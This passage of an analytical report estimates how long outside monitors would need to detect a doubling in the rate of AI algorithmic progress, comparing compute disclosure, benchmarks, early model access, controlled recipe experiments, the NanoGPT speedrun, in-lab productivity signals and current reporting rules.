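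They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. As compute F grew, the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to F^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and F^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute F, an LSTM needs compute proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or F^1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage thus grows as F^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of −0.089, so the newer components hardly changed how the advantage grows.

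These curves, extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP and combined with estimates from other studies, give a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.2 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 89% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which improved the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Faster growth in compute therefore also raises the measured rate. With an exponent of 0.39, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 0.9 doublings per year if compute grows fivefold per year, and by 1.8 if compute grows 25-fold.

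Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's results for 2017 to 2025 to make a similar comparison. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of models with the same modern design and increasing compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% per year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the paper treats the newer design's advantage over it as a constant factor of two.

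A monitor today would not use LSTMs as a baseline, so the effect matters now only if more recent innovations also depend on scale. Forethought thinks many do. The newer design in that example, the mixture of experts, uses only part of the model for each piece of text. One study estimates that it reduces the compute needed 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the advantage grows as compute increases. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly in small models, but nobody has measured how its efficiency gain changes with scale. If that gain also grows, a rapid increase in spending on compute could be mistaken for faster algorithmic progress.

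A more recent experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared years at equal compute. It combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, improved 1.57-fold per year, or 0.65 doublings. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period, and better recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. The annual rate is much slower than most published rates, but the models were small and the experiment left out reinforcement learning, which the paper credits with many of the gains of the last two years.

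In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the argument about scale considerable weight but objects to the long extrapolation. The Transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10^17, while the conclusions concern 10^23. The extrapolated gain is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. In the paper's own sensitivity check, changing that gap by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central value of 3,360, which is 1.8 to 2.6 times per year over 11 years. Ho also points out that scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely reason.

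In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes objects to counting such gains as algorithmic progress at all. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute, the usual method would still show years of progress, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

Byrnes also suspects that companies count some hardware growth twice. If a company buys more chips, communication between them may reduce the share of computing capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% might report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, though an outsider would see only more chips working at the usual rate. A company that expands its hardware faster would have more of these problems to fix, so its internal count of algorithmic gains could accelerate for that reason alone.

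### Changes in what the scores measure

Changes in how developers train, test and release their models can also affect how fast capability scores rise. The table lists four such changes and how they might have affected the 2024 acceleration.

| Change | Can it fake an acceleration? | Can it hide one? | Does it cancel between periods? | Likely effect in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train for the benchmarks | Yes, if they do it more | Yes, if they do it less | Only if the effect is equally strong in both | Some, in mathematics and coding |
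| Benchmarks saturate | Yes, when harder ones replace them | Yes | Not reliably | Uncertain |
| Models use more compute per answer | Yes, if this use starts to grow faster | Yes, if growth slows | Only if it grows equally fast in both | Probably large |
| Developers release models sooner or more often | Yes, during the change | No, but slower releases can | Once the schedule is stable | Small |

Training for benchmarks raises scores more than it raises general ability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, shared efficiency gains rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The efficiency gap between a developer's 90th- and 10th-percentile models also grew, from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A constant amount of training for benchmarks would add to the slope in both periods and could not create a break. But the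 arrival of reasoning models probably increased the effect in mathematics and coding, which suit reinforcement learning and are tested by many benchmarks.

Saturation usually hides progress, but a new benchmark can exaggerate it. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. The first models to do well could then get capability scores that are too high, which would make the end of the trend steeper. More results on the same benchmarks should reduce this error, but by then there may be newer benchmarks with the same problem.

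Faster releases can't explain much of the 2024 change. At the old rate, the progress of the 16 months up to GPT-5 would have taken about 31 months. To account for the difference, developers would have had to cut the delay between finishing research and releasing a model by 15 months. Releasing more models also raises the record a little, because the best of four noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two. With a scatter of 0.1 units, this is a one-time gain of about 0.05 units, or one month of progress.

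Compute per answer matters much more. A formula based only on training compute attributes the gains from reasoning models' longer work to better algorithms. This effect doesn't cancel between the periods, because models before the break did little such work. Ho estimates that early reasoning models had a gain equivalent to ten times as much training compute, which equals 0.39 units of capability. When GPT-5 came out, the new trend was about 0.45 units above the old one, so this single change could explain most of the difference. It could not explain why the difference kept growing, to roughly 16 points on Epoch AI's index, or about 0.67 units, by September 2026. Later gains could come from better algorithms, still longer reasoning or more post-training compute, and public data can't separate these.

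Models without built-in reasoning provide a partial check, since longer reasoning had little effect on their scores. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, shared efficiency was almost eight times as high between October 2023 and June 2024 as in the year before, but stayed the same over the next nine months. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out normal progress in those months, and most of the models were small. Still, they provide no evidence that ordinary algorithmic progress sped up in 2024. The record score among non-reasoning models rose quickly in the year up to GPT-4.5, but Mertens and colleagues attribute that model's high score mainly to its size.

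## Which data would shorten the wait, and by how much

A monitor who has Epoch AI's better compute estimates and six usable models a year needs about 16 months to detect a doubling in the rate of algorithmic progress, or 25 months if a jump is possible. (The main example gave 13 months because it used noise of one doubling instead of 1.3.) Controlled experiments could shorten the wait the most, to as little as three months. Seeing models before their release would save up to six months, exact compute figures about four, twice as many models about three, and better benchmarks only about one.

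### Training compute

If developers published exact compute figures, the twofold error typical of "Confident" estimates would disappear, leaving only the scatter in capability scores, about 0.86 doublings. The lag would fall from 16 months to 12. Disclosure would help more where the estimates are worse, cutting the lag from 23 months to 12 for "Likely" estimates and from 29 to 12 for "Speculative" ones.

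Disclosing training compute would also add usable models. Ho and colleagues checked their results by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and they could use only models whose training compute was known. If developers withhold enough compute figures that a monitor has three usable models a year instead of six, the lag at the same noise is 20 months. Publishing every figure would cut that lag by 40%.

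The most useful disclosure would list compute separately for the final training run, post-training, synthetic data and distillation. The last three can all make algorithms seem to speed up, so a figure for the final run alone wouldn't be enough. Developers could also publish the compute and scores of the smaller models they train with the same recipe, which would narrow the estimate of k, the value of extra compute.

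### Benchmarks

Better benchmarks would reduce the scatter in capability scores but not eliminate it, because some developers have better algorithms than others. If half of the variance is measurement error and better testing removes all of that error, the scatter falls from 0.86 doublings to 0.61. But as long as compute estimates are off by one doubling, total noise only falls from 1.3 doublings to 1.2, and the lag from 16 months to 15. With exact compute figures as well, the lag would be just under 10 months, so better scores shorten the lag much more once compute is known.

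Adding questions to benchmarks would do little by itself to shorten the wait. A model that gets half of a benchmark's 200 questions right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that equals about 0.4 doublings of efficiency, and averaging ten such benchmarks reduces it to 0.13. Most of the scatter must have other causes, such as models that are unusually good at certain tasks, or test conditions that differ between models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores depend on the task setup and on the software that lets a model act as an agent, which makes results from different setups hard to compare.

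Running the same tests on every model in the same way would remove the error that comes from differences in testing. If the results for each question were also published, a monitor could drop questions that had leaked into training data. It could also link an old benchmark to a harder one through the questions they share, so that the scale doesn't shift when the old one saturates. Harder tests will continue to be needed, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, according to Chan and colleagues.

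### More models, seen sooner

Doubling the number of usable models from 6 a year to 12 cuts the lag from 16 months to 13, if the extra models are independent. Unreleased models would be better additions because they include training runs that disappointed their developers. Public data omit most of those runs, so published models are a biased sample.

Getting access to models earlier shortens the wait more than testing a larger number of them. If developers release models six months after the underlying research, the full wait is 22 months. A monitor who can test each model as soon as training ends would wait 16 months. Early access also prevents false signals from changes in the release schedule.

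A developer already has early access and exact compute figures, but fewer models. With four frontier models a year and a scatter of 0.86 doublings, a developer that looks only at its own models needs about 14 months to detect the acceleration. If those models scatter half as much as the industry's, which is plausible for one company, the lag falls to about nine months.

With exact compute figures, better benchmarks and 12 models a year, an outside monitor with early access would need about eight months to detect an acceleration, compared with 22 today. Under these assumptions, observational data could not shorten the wait much further.

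### Training old and new recipes at equal compute

Testers could measure efficiency directly instead of inferring it from whatever models companies release. A tester trains models with an old recipe and a new one on the same hardware, and measures how much less compute the new recipe needs to reach the same score. The tester knows the compute exactly and can repeat each run.

In November 2025 Epoch AI published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose several experiments. One varies algorithms and training data separately to measure how much of the progress comes from data. Another randomly assigns different compute budgets to researchers and compares how much they achieve, which would show how far compute limits research. A third tests the same algorithms in training runs of several sizes to see whether gains in small runs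 carry over to large ones.

Ho and Whitfill designed these experiments to find out whether AI research could accelerate itself, but repeating the first design every quarter would also monitor the rate of progress. At 1.5 doublings per year, a recipe should gain 0.375 doublings in a quarter, and at twice that rate, 0.75. Suppose each quarterly comparison with a fixed older recipe has a standard error of 0.1 doublings. After one quarter at the faster rate, the new recipe would be 0.375 doublings, or 3.75 standard errors, above the old trend. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the acceleration 98% of the time.

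The monitor needs a second result to rule out a jump. The difference between the two results has an error of 0.14 doublings, which gives 84% power after six months.

No public experiment has been this precise. The closest is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compares yearly recipes from 2019 to 2025. The researchers looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each of five compute budgets, and trained at least three copies of most models from different random starting points.

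*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a rate of 1.57-fold per year at this scale, or 0.65 doublings per year. The one-standard-deviation range is 1.49 to 1.65, which is an error of about 0.44 doublings over the six years. If each quarterly comparison had an error that large, detecting an acceleration from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year would take three runs, or nine months. But detecting an acceleration from 0.65 to 1.3 doublings per year would take five runs, or 15 months, which is hardly better than the 16 months with public data.

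Reducing the error from 0.44 to 0.1 would take about 19 times as many runs if the error were entirely random, but some of it isn't. The researchers could tune settings such as the learning rate only to a limited extent, so they expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars. Repeating runs with the same badly tuned settings would not correct the tuning.

If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $3.44 an hour, a run of 10^19 FLOP takes about seven hours and costs $24. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs $24,000, so ten runs of each of two recipes would cost about half a million dollars a quarter. A single run of 10^25 FLOP costs $24 million. A large developer could afford a few of those, but not the dozens of repeats needed to make the error small.

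Small-scale experiments may also miss the innovations that matter most. Henry Josephson, who led the University of Chicago review of past advances, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the team tested several of them on a model with 165 million parameters. Three widely used components together gave a 3.5-fold gain, but multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. A quarterly test on small models could therefore show no acceleration even if progress at the frontier had accelerated.

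The result can also depend on which dataset a monitor picks to represent a year. The Pile came after OpenWebText but did worse in the yearly comparison, because its makers had aimed for variety (it includes patents and parliamentary proceedings) and the benchmarks mostly test English web prose. A monitor who took the Pile as the best dataset of its year would have seen progress in data go backwards. A monitor also has to test data and recipes together, because multiplying their separate gains can overstate the total. In the yearly comparison, the separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold.

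Outsiders don't know the leading companies' recipes, so those companies would have to run the comparison or let someone else run it on their premises. A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could submit last year's recipe as the new one, or tune the old recipe more carefully than the new one. An evaluator could make this harder by taking the new recipe from the logs of the latest production run and giving both recipes the same tuning budget.

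Even with a perfect measurement of each quarter's progress, randomness in progress itself could stretch the lag to years if the trend varies a lot. The three-month figure holds only if progress is steady, and a few years of quarterly experiments would be the best way to find out how steady it is.

### Public races to a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is the nearest thing to a continuous public experiment of this kind. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They may change the design, the training method and the code, but not the training data. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the date, time, code and contributors of each record up to early 2025. An analysis by METR (2026) extends the series to March 2026, and a post by Wang (2026) gives a June record of 77.34 seconds.

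| Date of record | Time, in minutes | Doublings of speed per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | – |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 2.4 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 18 |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 | 4.2 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 0.9 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | about 0.6 |

After four months without a record, this series had 11 records in seven weeks, which brought the time down from 31.4 minutes to 4.66. Anyone watching in November 2024 would have reported an enormous acceleration, but more people had joined, and they were mostly applying techniques that the rest of the field already used. METR found that nearly all of the first 20 records used imported or adapted ideas, and that one (Muon, a new training method) was original. A third of the later records were original.

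The series is much more regular after January 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) counts 82 records by April 2026 and finds that training time fell by 57% from record 19 onwards, with no single record contributing more than 8%. Training speed therefore doubled about once per year.

Timing noise is small by comparison. Contributors must submit enough repeated runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. A change in the timing rules in February 2025 added 2% to the current record, or 0.03 doublings. The main source of noise is therefore chance in when people find improvements. If improvements as small and frequent as these arrive independently, this noise adds up to about 0.2 doublings in a typical year. The random-walk formula then gives a lag of only about three months for a doubling of the speedrun's pace.

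That would be very fast detection, but only of an acceleration in the speedrun. The speedrun's pace depends on who takes part, and ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. It also depends on how much compute someone decides to use, so the trend could easily change because a company had idle chips. On a separate track that counts training steps instead of time, contributors can change little besides the optimizer, the part of the training method that updates the model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how AI agents worked on that track for two weeks, made about 10,000 runs on otherwise idle chips, and beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps by 60. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later set of 153 runs by 18 models, the best result was 2,726 steps.

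Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading open models, adopted Muon. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, the resulting model matched GPT-2 for $233, 2.5 times less than the $576 cost of an earlier replication. On the small model, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point. Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

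Over a longer period, the speedrun is consistent with a slow rate at small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the speedrun's starting point as roughly equivalent to GPT-2 in 2019 and spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years. This gives an improvement of 1.6 times per year, or 0.7 doublings, nearly all from using fewer operations rather than running them faster. A second public target gives a similar result. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or about 2.5 times per year. Dividing out a roughly elevenfold fall in the price of computation leaves about 1.8 times per year, or 0.8 doublings, which includes gains from better data.

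These races can't show how quickly the frontier advances, because they leave out large models, reinforcement learning and, in the speedrun, better data. They could still show whether people or AI agents have started to find small improvements faster. A lasting rise in the speedrun's pace, with the same number of contributors and the same spending on compute, would be a good reason to examine progress at the frontier more closely.

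METR has also used the speedrun to compare AI agents with people at equal cost. In its July note, it started agents from a record set in March 2026 and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and chips. When it reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but GPT-5.5 kept a gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

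METR calls the budget at which people begin to do better than an agent its expenditure horizon. This was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but the figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The ranking of models is more stable than the amounts, so repeating the test on each new model from the same starting point could reveal a trend. An old starting point is a problem, though, because newer models may have seen the records set after it in training.

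### Signs from inside the research process

AI could speed up research months before the resulting models come out, so changes in how researchers work might provide the earliest warning. The cleanest evidence would come from trials that randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI. METR says such experiments are very difficult to run accurately. A single trial measures only how much AI helps at that moment, so detecting an acceleration requires a series of them. Chan and colleagues say that comparisons over time are hard because each trial has different participants.

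Records of finished work are easier to collect. In *Contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase show signs of AI uplift*, Lee and Kwa (2026) studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent. They asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 changes, then added up the hours for each contributor and day. In the last quarter of 2025, 1.0% of these working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI (90% interval 0.5 to 2.0). The share rose to 5.1% in the next quarter (4.1 to 6.5) and 8.2% in the one after that.

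The first rise was clear within a single quarter, much sooner than any test on capability scores could detect a change. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat each day as independent, even though the same 41 people appear repeatedly. Lee and Kwa regard their estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The results also depend on the type of work. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work fell from 15% in the quarter when the project launched to 7% in the next, presumably because new projects need large blocks of new code.

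The share of code that AI writes also rose early, but it has little room left to rise. At Anthropic it went from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, so it can't double again even if AI becomes ten times as useful. Code per engineer has no such ceiling, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Kwa (2026) calculates that the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic implies that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

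Anthropic also gives every new model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the task stays the same, the results form a cleaner series than surveys or counts of code. But the task has a clear goal and quick feedback, which much of AI research lacks.

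Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research. Besides staff surveys and compute efficiency, the measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide compute among activities, and how much of the research budget is spent on compute rather than people. If companies ran ever more AI agents on their own research, the last two should show it. Compute budgets would also help to distinguish the effect of faster algorithms from that of larger training runs. Staff numbers are harder to interpret, because they might fall as AI replaces researchers or rise as AI makes each researcher more valuable.

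None of these measures shows how much faster algorithms are improving. With the weights on labour that Greenblatt considers plausible, researchers would have to work between 2.7 and 10 times as fast to double the rate of algorithmic progress without extra compute for experiments. A monitor could therefore know the researchers' productivity exactly and still not know whether the rate had doubled. Ho and Whitfill's experiment with random compute budgets would help to narrow that range.

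### What developers have to report

Current rules make few of these data public. The EU's AI Act comes closest for compute. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The compute they report is supposed to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which public estimates often miss. The AI Office could therefore get most of the benefit of disclosed compute, but outsiders get only a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't require developers to compare old and new recipes at equal compute.

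California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. They also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries might reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, but the law doesn't require the compute figures or test results that a monitor would need to place it on a trend.

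Under the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, developers agreed to hire outside auditors. These auditors could check compute records and see models early, but the accord covers internal controls, and auditing those doesn't require measuring the rate of progress. Dario Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside the labs. If adopted, this could provide early access to models, and also controlled comparisons if the evaluators were allowed to rerun old training recipes.

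### The case against disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Rivals who know a model's score and its compute can work out how efficient its developer is. According to Mertens and colleagues, compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, so rivals could also use a compute figure to estimate roughly what it would cost to catch up. Recipes are even more sensitive, because every evaluator who can run a company's best recipe is another person from whom a competitor or a foreign government might steal it.

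A monitor doesn't need all of that information. A developer could report each model's compute as a multiple of the compute used for an earlier flagship model and keep the absolute amount secret, because a constant proportional error in compute doesn't change the slope of a trend. The monitor would have to estimate a separate starting level for each developer, which would make the slope estimate somewhat less precise. For controlled comparisons, the developer could keep the recipe on its own machines and release only the efficiency gain, with an auditor checking how it chose and tuned the two recipes.

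Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive measures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They rate the commercial sensitivity of compute efficiency as only low to moderate, and lower for an industry total. Leaders may want to advertise their figures, while companies that have fallen behind may prefer to hide them, so a voluntary system would tend to miss the slower companies. The average could then seem to speed up just because a slower company stopped reporting.

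Most of these data would take little effort to provide, since developers already know their own compute and can easily share test results. A serious objection to controlled comparisons near frontier scale is that each extra run uses chips that could train a product or test a new idea.

The table ranks the data by the lag in detecting a rise from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year. The baseline lag is 16 months, or 25 if a jump is possible, plus any delay before release. The lags for the speedrun and for signs inside the research process are for detecting changes in those series, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

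| Data | Error removed | New lag, in months | Lag if a jump is possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly comparisons at equal compute, error of 0.1 doublings | Compute errors and differences between developers | 3 | 6 | Secret recipes; cost at large scale |
| The same, error of 0.44 doublings | The same, less precisely | 9 | 15 | Small runs may miss gains at the frontier |
| Exact compute, better benchmarks and 12 models a year | Most measurement error | 8 | 12 | Needs several companies to cooperate |
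| Access before release | Release delay of about six months | 16 instead of 22 | 25 instead of 31 | Security; company consent |
| Exact training compute | Twofold error in compute | 12 | 19 | Trade secrets |
| Twice as many models | Part of the scatter, by averaging | 13 | 20 | Few independent frontier models exist |
| Better benchmarks alone | Half the variance in capability scores | 15 | 23 | Saturation; cost of new tests |
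| NanoGPT speedrun | Compute and data errors, at small scale | About 3, for the speedrun's own pace | Unknown | Weak link to the frontier |
| Signs inside the research process | Delay between research and release | About 3, for a large change in coding output | Unknown | Uncertain step from productivity to progress |
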